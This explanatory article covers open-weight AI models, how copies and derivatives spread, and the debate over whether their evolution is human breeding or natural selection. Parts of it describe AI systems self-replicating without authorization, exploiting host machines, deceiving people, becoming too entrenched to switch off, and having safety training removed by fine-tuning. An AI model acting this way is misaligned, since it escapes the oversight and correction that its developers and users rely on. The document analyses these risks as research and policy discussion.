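# Open-weight AI models and human control over which copies spread

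## What changes when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running a trained model costs far less. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model, and with some skill can alter it and pass the altered version on.

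While a developer keeps a model's weights private, it decides how many copies exist and which versions stay in service. After publication, each person or organisation with a copy makes those decisions separately, mostly without knowing who else has one. Whether humans as a group still control which models multiply under those conditions is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how copying works.

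### Degrees of openness

People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute. A model has more parts than a program, including the training data, the training code and the resulting weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases advertised as open include the weights but not the data or the full code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative. None included the data recipe that the definition requires. Some licences also fall short. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictions on use that open-source software normally lacks.

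The missing training data makes it much harder to find out how a model learned what it learned, but it hardly hinders the model's spread, because running, altering and sharing the model require only the weights and some widely available software.

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Nobody outside the company can use a fully closed model, and their example is Google's Flamingo. Some developers let the public use a model through a single application, as Midjourney does with its image generator. Others accept requests from outside programs through an interface called an API, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means continuing its training on their own examples, while the weights stayed on machines under the company's control. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. BLOOM, from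 the research collaboration BigScience, also comes with its training code and data but has some licence conditions. A fully open model provides all of this without those conditions.

The scale is gradual for researchers, but control over copying changes sharply between GPT-5, which is offered through an API, and Llama 4, whose weights can be downloaded. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API chooses the training examples, but the company stores the result and can delete it. If the customer fine-tunes a downloaded model instead, they keep the resulting file and the company can't delete it.

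### From release to a laptop

Many separate choices lie between a developer's release of a model and its arrival on a person's computer. Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models, is an example. Google designed the smallest versions for phones and browsers, while the largest, with 31 billion weights, comes close to server-grade performance on local hardware. Google chose the sizes, the licence and the release date, and uploaded the files to Kaggle and to Hugging Face, the main public host for AI models. Every later decision about copying the files involved other people or organisations.

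Once a model's weights are published, anyone who downloads them can decide whether to share them further. Most people who download a model only want to run it, but some offer it to others. For example, the Chinese hosting platform GitCode carries a mirror of Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-26B-A4B*, including its description and its permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Someone chose to make the model available there too, as the licence allows.

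A holder can then change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which adjusts the published weights using new material, such as legal documents, text in a minority language, or conversations in which the model never refuses a request. Whoever picks the material decides how the new version behaves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model of its time, for under $200 of computing. Some fine-tuners publish a complete new set of weights, while others publish an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the original.

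Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models without new training, in the hope that the result will have the strengths of each. The simplest method is to average the weights number by number. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the platform's guide to describing an uploaded model, gives the example of a merge of InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4, both of which are derivatives made by other people. Whoever does the merging chooses the models and their proportions, and needs the agreement of the models' makers only where a licence requires it.

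Many of these files are still too large for an ordinary computer, and here quantization comes in: storing each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 31 billion weights takes up about 62 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up about 16, plus a little overhead. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe how the common method works. It divides the weights into small blocks and replaces every weight in a block with a whole-number code, of which 4 bits allow sixteen. It also stores a scale for each block, so that

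weight ≈ scale × code.

For example, with a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.103 is stored as code 5, and the program that runs the model reads it back as 0.10. (The real format also stores a minimum value for some blocks.) The software searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error, and it can prioritize accuracy for the weights that mattered most when the model processed a sample of text. Whoever quantizes the model chooses that sample and the number of bits.

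That person is usually someone other than the model's developer. For its *Gemma 4* collection, for example, ggml-org converted Google's models to GGUF and uploaded them under its own name. GGUF is the file format read by llama.cpp, ggml-org's popular program for running models locally. Hugging Face encourages this practice and advises publishers to put quantized versions in separate repositories, so that people with modest hardware can use them. Because the redistributor doesn't want to change the model, it is easy to overlook that it decides which models get a convenient version.

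Other accounts can then re-upload the files under their own names. For example, the account npario offers a quantized Gemma, *gemma-4-E4B-it-GGUF*, whose page refers readers to a guide and a quantization method from Unsloth, another redistributor. Npario probably re-uploaded Unsloth's files, and if so, a user of this copy is at least three steps removed from Google.

Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent in an optional metadata field, and the site then displays the new model as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version of the parent. *modelDNA* (2026), a study of how to verify such claims, counted 2.9 million model repositories on the platform in July 2026 and cited an earlier measurement in which more than 60% documented no parent.

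A user can download and run an open-weight model by typing a single line. Ollama, a program that fetches models by name and runs them, accepts the address of any GGUF repository on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, Ollama downloads a 4-bit version called Q4_K_M by default if the repository has one, and otherwise some reasonable alternative. The people who wrote that default therefore choose the version for every user who does not override it. Hugging Face's examples of models to try also influence which models users copy. One of them is an "abliterated" Llama 3.1, whose weights someone edited so that it would stop refusing requests.

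The last step is the application. The page for npario's file includes ready-made commands that start the model on the user's machine and make it the default in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act as an agent. The test message in those commands is "Hello from Hugging Face", which suggests that the platform generated them, not the uploader. After running them, the user talks to OpenClaw and may not think about Gemma at all. This doesn't require exotic hardware. Notebookcheck's *Gemma 4 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the 31-billion-weight version ran on a small desktop computer at just over 10 tokens (word fragments) per second, faster than most people read, and that two of the smaller versions ran at more than 40. However, the machine had 128 gigabytes of memory, and the largest model could use over 80 of them when processing very long texts.

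Few models go through all of these steps. Npario's Gemma, for example, seems to have skipped fine-tuning and merging. But each step that does occur has its own decision-maker, who doesn't need permission from the previous one unless a licence requires it.

### The same journey with a closed model

Most of this chain does not exist for a closed model. An application sends the user's request to servers that run the model for the developer, and the servers return an answer but never the weights. The developer arranges for more copies when demand grows, and replaces a faulty version for all users at once, whether or not they want the replacement.

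According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate suspicious activity, cut off a customer, strengthen a safeguard or discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and it may not even know that the copy exists.

Developers of closed models have imperfect control over them. Customers find ways around safeguards, and researchers have stripped safety training from a closed model through its own fine-tuning interface. But the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access to the modified model. Theft would be worse, because stolen weights can spread as freely as published ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

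### Why nobody can recall the weights

A weights file can run on a computer with no internet connection, without contacting the developer, and no copy depends on another. When Hugging Face deletes a repository, people can no longer download the model from that address, but copies already on their computers are unchanged, and mirrors on other platforms can still be downloaded. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that the same is true of models that no longer refuse requests, since repackaged copies remain in other accounts and registries after one upstream repository is removed.

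When a host removes a model, Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. A motivated person can still obtain the model if anyone has rehosted or kept a copy.

Repairs are difficult for the same reason as recalls. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, and on Hugging Face it can link the old page to the new one, but each holder decides whether to switch. Someone who built a product on the old version may have good reasons to keep it, and someone who wants the flaw has stronger ones. Licences legally bind users but can't stop anyone from copying or running the files, so they work only as far as somebody enforces them. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models even though the licence expressly prohibited it.

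A published model will still fall out of use if people stop downloading it, even if nobody bans it. Holders delete files to free up space, newer models come out, and software drops support for old formats. The developer can neither force this decline nor prevent it.

### Copying as reproduction

Reproduction of an AI model means making copies or derivatives of it. A copy has the same weights as its source. A derivative has weights made by fine-tuning, merging, editing or compressing another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, uses nearly the same definition. It counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then undergoes training, quantization or merging. If two models share an architecture or code but each was trained from scratch, neither is a derivative of the other.

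Biologists explain evolution with three ingredients, all of which have counterparts among open-weight models. One is variation, the differences between members of a population. Fine-tuning produces large differences and quantization small ones, but either may make the new version behave unlike the one the developer tested. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of the original model is weak evidence about its derivatives.

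A fine-tuned model inherits most of its parent's abilities, along with weaknesses such as susceptibility to certain attacks. The resemblance is in the weights and doesn't depend on how the uploader described the model. *modelDNA* lists at least ten papers that found traces of ancestry surviving fine-tuning, merging and quantization. In September 2024, the model Reflection-70B was briefly regarded as a breakthrough fine-tune, but outsiders discredited the claims about it by comparing its weights with those of other models.

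A copy may also differ from the original model. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough detail about how its files were made for an outsider to rebuild them bit for bit. The problem was mostly the missing records rather than the files. For four repositories, the researchers worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly. But an ordinary user has no practical way to tell a faithful conversion from a tampered one.

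Selection means that some variants leave more copies than others. A variant's fitness is how many copies or descendants it leaves relative to the others. In April 2026 the download counter for ggml-org's conversions of Gemma 4 showed about 85,000 for the smallest model, 141,000 for the next size and 251,000 for the 26-billion-weight version. Download counts are a rough guide to fitness, because one person can download a file many times and a popular file may have no descendants. The differences may come from users' tastes, redistributors' habits or a default in Ollama. Writers on the evolution of AI disagree about whether many such choices amount to breeding or to something closer to natural selection.

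### Open and closed models in late 2026

How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index used. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

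The lag has been about this long for some time. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Mozilla cites a somewhat longer average of about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap for hacking and related skills. These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the most capable models that exist. Even so, a closed developer that withholds or withdraws a dangerous ability can expect a comparable one to appear within months in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

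The open-weight models closest to the frontier are too large for most people to run at home. According to Mozilla's figures, in September 2026 the best model that fitted on a single server was ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor was twenty-three points below.

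## Is choice by many people breeding or natural selection?

Open-weight models differ from one another, pass on most of their traits and leave unequal numbers of copies. These conditions meet a common minimal definition of evolution by natural selection. Dogs in a kennel and bacteria in a patient taking antibiotics also meet it, but nobody expects them to evolve in the same direction. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI resembles the dogs or the bacteria, and since April 2026 part of the dispute has been about open weights.

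### Competition among AIs

Dan Hendrycks made the argument that the others answer in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His first premise is that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise determine which systems survive. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

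Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and selection. Hendrycks counts inheritance even when developers train a new model from scratch but reuse an old architecture or dataset, so the population is much wider than the family trees of copied and altered weights on Hugging Face. Inheritance is easier to show in those family trees, because each derivative starts from its parent's weights.

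To show that the logic applies outside biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. When offspring are faithful copies, the equation reduces to

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose that half of the models on a platform have some trait (z = 1) and half lack it (z = 0), and that each model with the trait leaves three copies while each of the others leaves one. The covariance is then 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the share of models with the trait rises by 0.25, from a half to three quarters. The answer is the same whether a careful breeder, a software default or a self-copying program caused the difference. That generality is what Hendrycks wants from the equation, and it is also where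 the critics attack.

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it to propagate at the expense of others, whether or not it has any motives. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense. It makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Hendrycks expects competitive markets to favour selfish behaviour too. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can do, plus some profitable things that the law-abiding agent can't, so companies that use it will tend to win. And if one AI is easy to switch off while another is so embedded in a company's operations that removing it would harm the company, the second will probably stay.

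Hendrycks uses a very broad notion of selfishness, in which an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a combine harvester might also be selfish. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish AIs will spread, but the conclusion is less frightening because many of these AIs would be ordinary products.

Hendrycks argues in an appendix that selection among AIs can be natural rather than artificial even though people choose which ones to build and use, because people who are nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. Selecting an AI for its competitiveness produces much the same outcome as natural selection would, so on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". A developer who selects against selfish traits may only make its own agents less fit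 while others build fitter ones, and once people depend on an agent it may be too late to select at all. Open weights weaken the cautious developer's position further, because a less scrupulous competitor can download that developer's agent and alter it instead of building one from scratch.

### Degrees of Darwinism

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. They build on the work of Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who holds that natural selection comes in degrees. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the features that make evolution more or less typical. These include how accurately individuals replicate, whether small changes in a design usually bring small changes in fitness, and how far success depends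 on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Populations that score high on all of these are the textbook cases. Empires are marginal because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing, and so are most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not vary.

Boudry and Friederich think that AI is some way from the textbook cases of natural selection. An animal gets its genes from one or two parents, so animal lineages branch like a tree. AI developers borrow from everyone, including competitors, and sometimes literally merge models. Boudry and Friederich expected open-source sharing to make developers borrow especially freely. New AI systems also tend to arrive in large, deliberate leaps. They argue that the theory of natural selection explains less as lineages mix more and the leaps get bigger.

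When traits pass between lineages, the process can be less typically Darwinian and still help a harmful trait spread. Bacteria exchange genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, points out that this is how bacteria pick up antibiotic resistance without waiting for the right mutation.

Boudry and Friederich, though, think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can design the variants and choose among them, and the choosing matters more. If nobody chooses, a trait spreads because it helps its bearers survive and reproduce, as selfishness often does. People who choose spread the traits they want, which may well be the opposite of those that would succeed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because Hendrycks uses the minimal definition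 to show that AIs undergo natural selection, but the evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Dogs easily meet that criterion, but house cats barely do, since most of them choose their own mates. Breeders have selected many dog breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks humans or stop it from breeding. Dog breeding involves variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, so it meets Lewontin's conditions, but it produces the opposite of a selfish animal. Boudry and Friederich put current AI in the same category because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight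 variations.

Domesticated animals and AIs can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs and got them, and an army that selected AIs for lethality would have domesticated AIs that kill people. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome follows the breeder's wishes, so dominance and self-preservation won't appear by default.

Hendrycks's point about competition still needs an answer, because a breeder under commercial pressure may not be free to select the traits it wants. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete hard yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. They make a similar argument about nuclear power, but admit that the comparison with AI is imperfect. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI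 can go wrong in countless ways, and its engineers understand it less well than nuclear engineers understand a reactor. The comparison seems weaker still for open weights, because an anonymous uploader of a fine-tuned model, unlike an airline, has no reputation to lose and no regulator that can stop them.

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, they would "go feral" like escaped farm animals. Given a source of variation, blind selection could then take over, and they agree with Hendrycks that the result could be a grave danger. (They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case it would not be blind either.) To prevent this, they say, humans must always control the reproduction of AI systems, and decisions to copy some and discard others must follow "some overarching principles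 of planning for the further development of AI". A single company can meet that standard, but the thousands of strangers who download, merge and re-upload a published model don't have a common plan.

### The objection from open weights

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. By evolvable AI they mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls.

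Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a detailed response to the paper, that the difference between breeding and natural selection is close to that between domesticated and feral. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's examples help show where it lies. Engineers who use genetic algorithms are breeding solutions. They generate many candidates, keep those that score best on a test they chose, and vary them again. Tierra, by contrast, is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets them a goal, yet parasites and arms races appear, though only inside a sealed simulation.

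The two sides disagree about an intermediate case, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The modified agents get better at modifying agents, which the PNAS paper describes as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because humans wrote the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring. He classifies the process by who sets the selection criterion, however automatic the rest is.

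Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich's argument presumes centralized control over copying and variation. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that where weights are open, copying and altering a model takes few resources, and many selectors, including users, hobbyists and competitors, influence which variants do well. To them this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry and Friederich concede that feral AI would be gravely dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this danger is not hypothetical, because decentralized settings already provide the conditions for it.

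They also argue that a developer's good choices may not last. Selection acts on a model at several stages of its life, and the company that trains it controls only the early ones. Even if the company selects for docility, platforms downstream may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers may select for usefulness in attacks. Each later stage can bring back traits that an earlier stage removed. This is easy to imagine for open weights, because fine-tuning is cheap and a holder who dislikes a model's refusals can train them away. But that doesn't show how many holders do so, or whether others copy the result.

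Another of their objections would apply even to a single careful breeder. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for bigger ears, and neither trait made breeding harder to control. AI developers breed for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, explains that more intelligent systems would be better able to deceive people and escape, so breeding for intelligence would weaken the breeder's control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which programmers have selected for strength for decades. Programs that no grandmaster can beat are still as easy to switch off as ever. The example shows that greater ability doesn't always weaken control, but a chess program can only choose moves, whereas developers now build models to write code and operate computers.

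Because of these worries, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the institute's statement. They argue that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

As a made-up example, suppose there are a million copies of a self-replicating program, and one in a thousand has a trait that helps it hide. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait. About 5% of the survivors have the trait after one sweep, and about 71% after two. Only about 350 copies remain by then, but if they can multiply again, the next population will be much harder to remove.

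The argument is strongest for programs that replicate by themselves and inherit the ability to hide. A weights file on a hosting platform doesn't hide. When a deleted model reappears under another name, a person has usually uploaded it again, and models derived from it don't inherit the renaming because it isn't encoded in the weights. Removing models from platforms may still select for models with determined fans, but this need not make the models themselves harder to control.

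Absolute central control also rules out publishing weights, because a developer that must approve every copy can't give the file to anyone who asks for it. The recommendation therefore amounts to an argument against open release of any model capable of evolving, and how widely it applies depends on which models those are.

### The many-breeders reply

Boudry responds to the point about central control by arguing that many people with idiosyncratic tastes are still selectors. Domestication was hardly ever centrally controlled. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from countless decisions by thousands of people, many of whom were not trying to improve the breed. If that was domestication, then so is what thousands of people do when they pick, alter and share models.

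Boudry adds that variety may even be a protection. Hendrycks fears that competition will push AIs towards one selfish, power-seeking type. This convergence is less likely if people want many different things from their models, just as dog breeders with different aims produced both the greyhound and the dachshund.

Boudry doesn't claim that all these breeders mean well. Someone who selects a model for its skill at hacking, or for keeping lonely people online, may do serious harm. But that person chose the trait for a human purpose, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and is to blame for the harm. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that what people breed might control them instead, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis plants for more THC. Boudry thinks this way of talking is pointless, because saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people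 into breeding poodles explains no more than saying that people like fluffy dogs.

The reply is right about the history. Darwin distinguished the methodical selection of a breeder with a goal from the unconscious selection of people who simply favour certain animals, and Boudry and Friederich discuss both. *Getting Back to Nature*, a later review of how domesticated species return to the wild, likewise attributes the traits of domesticated species to both deliberate choice and the unintended effects of human propagation. Domestication therefore doesn't require coordination, or even intention.

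However, the same history makes domestication a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Farmers who unconsciously changed a crop controlled which plants reproduced, but they had no useful control over the direction of change because they didn't know there was one. Boudry and Friederich mention potato breeders whose plants sometimes turned out poisonous. The many-breeders reply shows that humans do the selecting, but it does not show that they get what they want. It is also hard to reconcile with the "overarching principles of planning" that Boudry and Friederich asked for earlier, since medieval farmers had none.

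Choice by many people preserves variety only in traits on which their tastes differ. Dogs vary widely in size and coat because breeders wanted different sizes and coats, but nearly all dogs tolerate people because nearly every breeder wanted that. Similarly, if most holders of open-weight models prefer a model that refuses less, or one that flatters them, they will push the whole population that way even if they disagree about other traits. Dog breeds also stay distinct because breeders stop them from mixing, whereas anyone is free to merge two open-weight models from different lineages.

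Even without convergence, someone may produce a dangerous model. If each of 10,000 independent holders had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a particular dangerous variant, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. Having more breeders with more varied tastes makes it more likely that some model becomes dangerous, even though it makes it less likely that every model does. Boudry's argument addresses Hendrycks's worry about the composition of the population, but it is less help against a rare model that can do great damage on its own, or one that can copy itself.

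### The letters of July 2026

Boudry condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", which the journal published with a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) do not mention open weights, the number of selectors, crops or dogs. They also do not defend their comparison with ecology or explain why many breeders would not count as breeders. Their letter is short, and they may have had other priorities.

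Some of their arguments would matter even if Boudry were right about this. They argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its "phenotype", the behaviour they can observe. Behavioural tests often miss rare catastrophic failures, since a model that fails once in a million uses will probably pass a thousand tests. Breeding can therefore go wrong even under full human control. They add that usefulness trades off against controllability, which makes the problem worse.

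A mathematical model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, shows what can happen when selection relies on the wrong test. They imagine a population in which a fraction f of individuals take action A and the rest take action B. In each generation A succeeds with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and only individuals that chose the successful action reproduce. In the long run the population grows fastest when f = p. Any other mix costs it an amount of logarithmic growth per generation equal to

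p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Now suppose that p is 0.8 but the evaluator treats 0.5 as ideal. The population settles at f = 0.5, where the loss is about 0.19, so each generation is typically about 18% smaller than it could have been. If the agents try more variants in each generation, they reach the wrong mix sooner, and their measured performance keeps improving as they approach it. The agents in this model direct their own search, so it applies to human breeders only by analogy. But it suggests that adding breeders won't correct the error if they all rely on the same flawed benchmark.

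Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds to the phenotype argument by arguing that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years, people bred dogs by looking at the dogs, without knowing anything about genetics. This is true, and it answers the suggestion that opaque models can't be domesticated, but it doesn't address the worry about rare failures. Dog breeders could live with an occasional bad dog, but whether people could live with an occasional bad model depends on what the model can do.

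In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues also raise deception, which they think could give AI systems leverage over people and eventually the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry thinks that language models that appear to deceive are imitating human text. In biology, successful deception spreads the genes that produce it, but Boudry argues that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend at all on whether it fools anyone.

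This seems less true of open-weight models than of closed ones. When users pick models by trying them out, a model that seems more honest or capable than it is may well get more downloads and more derivatives. This can happen without any model having goals. Hendrycks had listed merely appearing useful among the traits that help an AI spread. Boudry and Friederich are right that an evolutionary account of deception would require the effect to accumulate over generations of derivatives, but it is unknown whether the effect is large enough to do so.

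The most direct challenge is self-replication. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which language models exploited weaknesses in host machines to copy themselves without authorization. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities would allow a change from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. If a model can copy itself to new machines, the number of people breeding models and the differences in their tastes no longer matter much. Open weights remove one obstacle, because the weights of an open-weight model running on a laptop are already on its disk, while a closed model would have to obtain its weights from the company's servers.

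Part of the exchange is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against grave harm. They conclude that regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution also has downsides, and blames it for needless opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Counting downloads could not settle that disagreement. Open release involves a similar tradeoff, because a ban would also sacrifice whatever good the published models do.

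On 10 July, PNAS published a different sort of letter. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, like the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but complain that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They would have assessors look for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, adapters, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
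- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Something exerts selection, such as benchmarks, engagement, market success or the evasion of controls.
- The system has access to an environment, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

This checklist fits open-weight models better than the choice between two scenarios does. The models on a platform like Hugging Face clearly have inheritance, variation and selection, and agent software gives many of them access to an environment. They mostly don't replicate themselves, since people do the copying. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of ancestry, including adapters and merges, and to be able to revoke every variant. Ancestry records are feasible for published weights but often missing, and nobody can revoke a copy that someone else has downloaded.

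### What is left to find out

Both sides hold that bred and wild populations can equally satisfy Lewontin's conditions, so meeting them proves little about danger. The danger depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction, as Boudry puts it in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Both sides accept that people downstream of a developer can select for harmful traits. They also agree that AIs reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate, and that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral one day, by accident or malice, but expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses rather than a catastrophe.

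Part of the remaining question is how to define "breeding", which facts about who copied what can't settle. If it means that humans decide what gets copied, then open-weight models are bred. But it could also mean that somebody steers the population towards a goal, which many separate holders don't obviously do.

Other claims can be tested with evidence on open-weight models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that many selectors determine which variants do well. That would be wrong if a few companies and redistributors made most of the choices that affect which variants spread. Boudry says that selectors' tastes diverge, and one can check whether popular derivatives differ from their parents in many directions or mostly in the same one. The claim that later stages of selection undo a developer's safety training holds only if altered models leave more copies than the originals, or at least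 keep a lasting share of users. Evidence could also show whether holders can tell what they are copying. If they can't, even a conscientious breeder only partly knows what they are selecting.

The experiments that Müller and colleagues cite show that models can copy themselves, but they don't show an established feral population. Surviving in the wild is much harder for a model than copying itself once in an experiment, because it would have to find computers to run on, pay for them or steal them, and go unnoticed for months while its copies vary and compete.

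## How many parties run and modify open-weight models?

When Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare open-weight models to an ecosystem, they assume that many independent parties influence which models do well. Millions of people probably run a model on their own computers, but far fewer publish modified or repackaged models, and these publishers are the ones whose choices other users are most likely to copy.

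Five groups need separate counts. Developers train base models. Modifiers fine-tune, merge or edit those models, and redistributors convert them into convenient formats. Organisations deploy models in products, research or internal systems, and individuals run them on their own machines. The groups overlap, since a hobbyist who runs a model may also fine-tune it and upload the result. No register lists the members of any group, so every estimate relies on traces such as downloads, repositories, scientific papers and servers that answer requests from the internet.

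### What a download measures

Most claims about the popularity of open-weight models start from Hugging Face's download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts any request to the servers that host a model's files as a download. This includes requests from a person who clicks a button and from a test script that fetches the model again whenever a programmer changes the code.

Suppose a script downloads a model 50 times a day for a year, while a company with 10,000 employees downloads it once and runs it on an internal server. A raw counter records 18,250 downloads for the script and one for the company. Counting each user at most once a day reduces the script's total to 365, but the script still looks far more important than the company.

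*Economies of Open Intelligence*, several of whose authors work at Hugging Face, applies that daily limit. The study covers the platform's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Its authors dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Trained annotators then recorded the size, origin and training methods of 2,875 models, each of which had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in a sample week. These models account for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) later gave the same percentage for the top 200 models alone, apparently by mistake.)

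Even with the daily limit, old models look more popular than they are. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its own tests, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else. For their main analysis, the researchers therefore counted only downloads of models less than a year old at the time.

Raw counts can be much less accurate. The study's public dashboard uses them, and a table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 2.7 billion downloads of recent models, or 44.2% of the total. That implies a total of about 6.1 billion, nearly three times what the study found for all models over five years. China's share of recent-model downloads was 17.1% in the de-duplicated data. The counting rule can change how countries rank as well as the totals.

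The most extreme case may be all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers for use in search. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, it had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. That is over seven million a day, on a site, Hugging Face, that had 13 million users in 2025. Software must account for nearly all of these downloads. AI agents now add to this traffic, and Hugging Face publishes data on how coding agents use its site. When an agent makes a request, a person may or may not be waiting for the result.

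Other errors make the count too low. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models, so thousands of customers may use a model that the company downloaded once. Some holders also get their files from sources Hugging Face can't track, such as ModelScope in China, Ollama's own library, or a colleague's hard drive.
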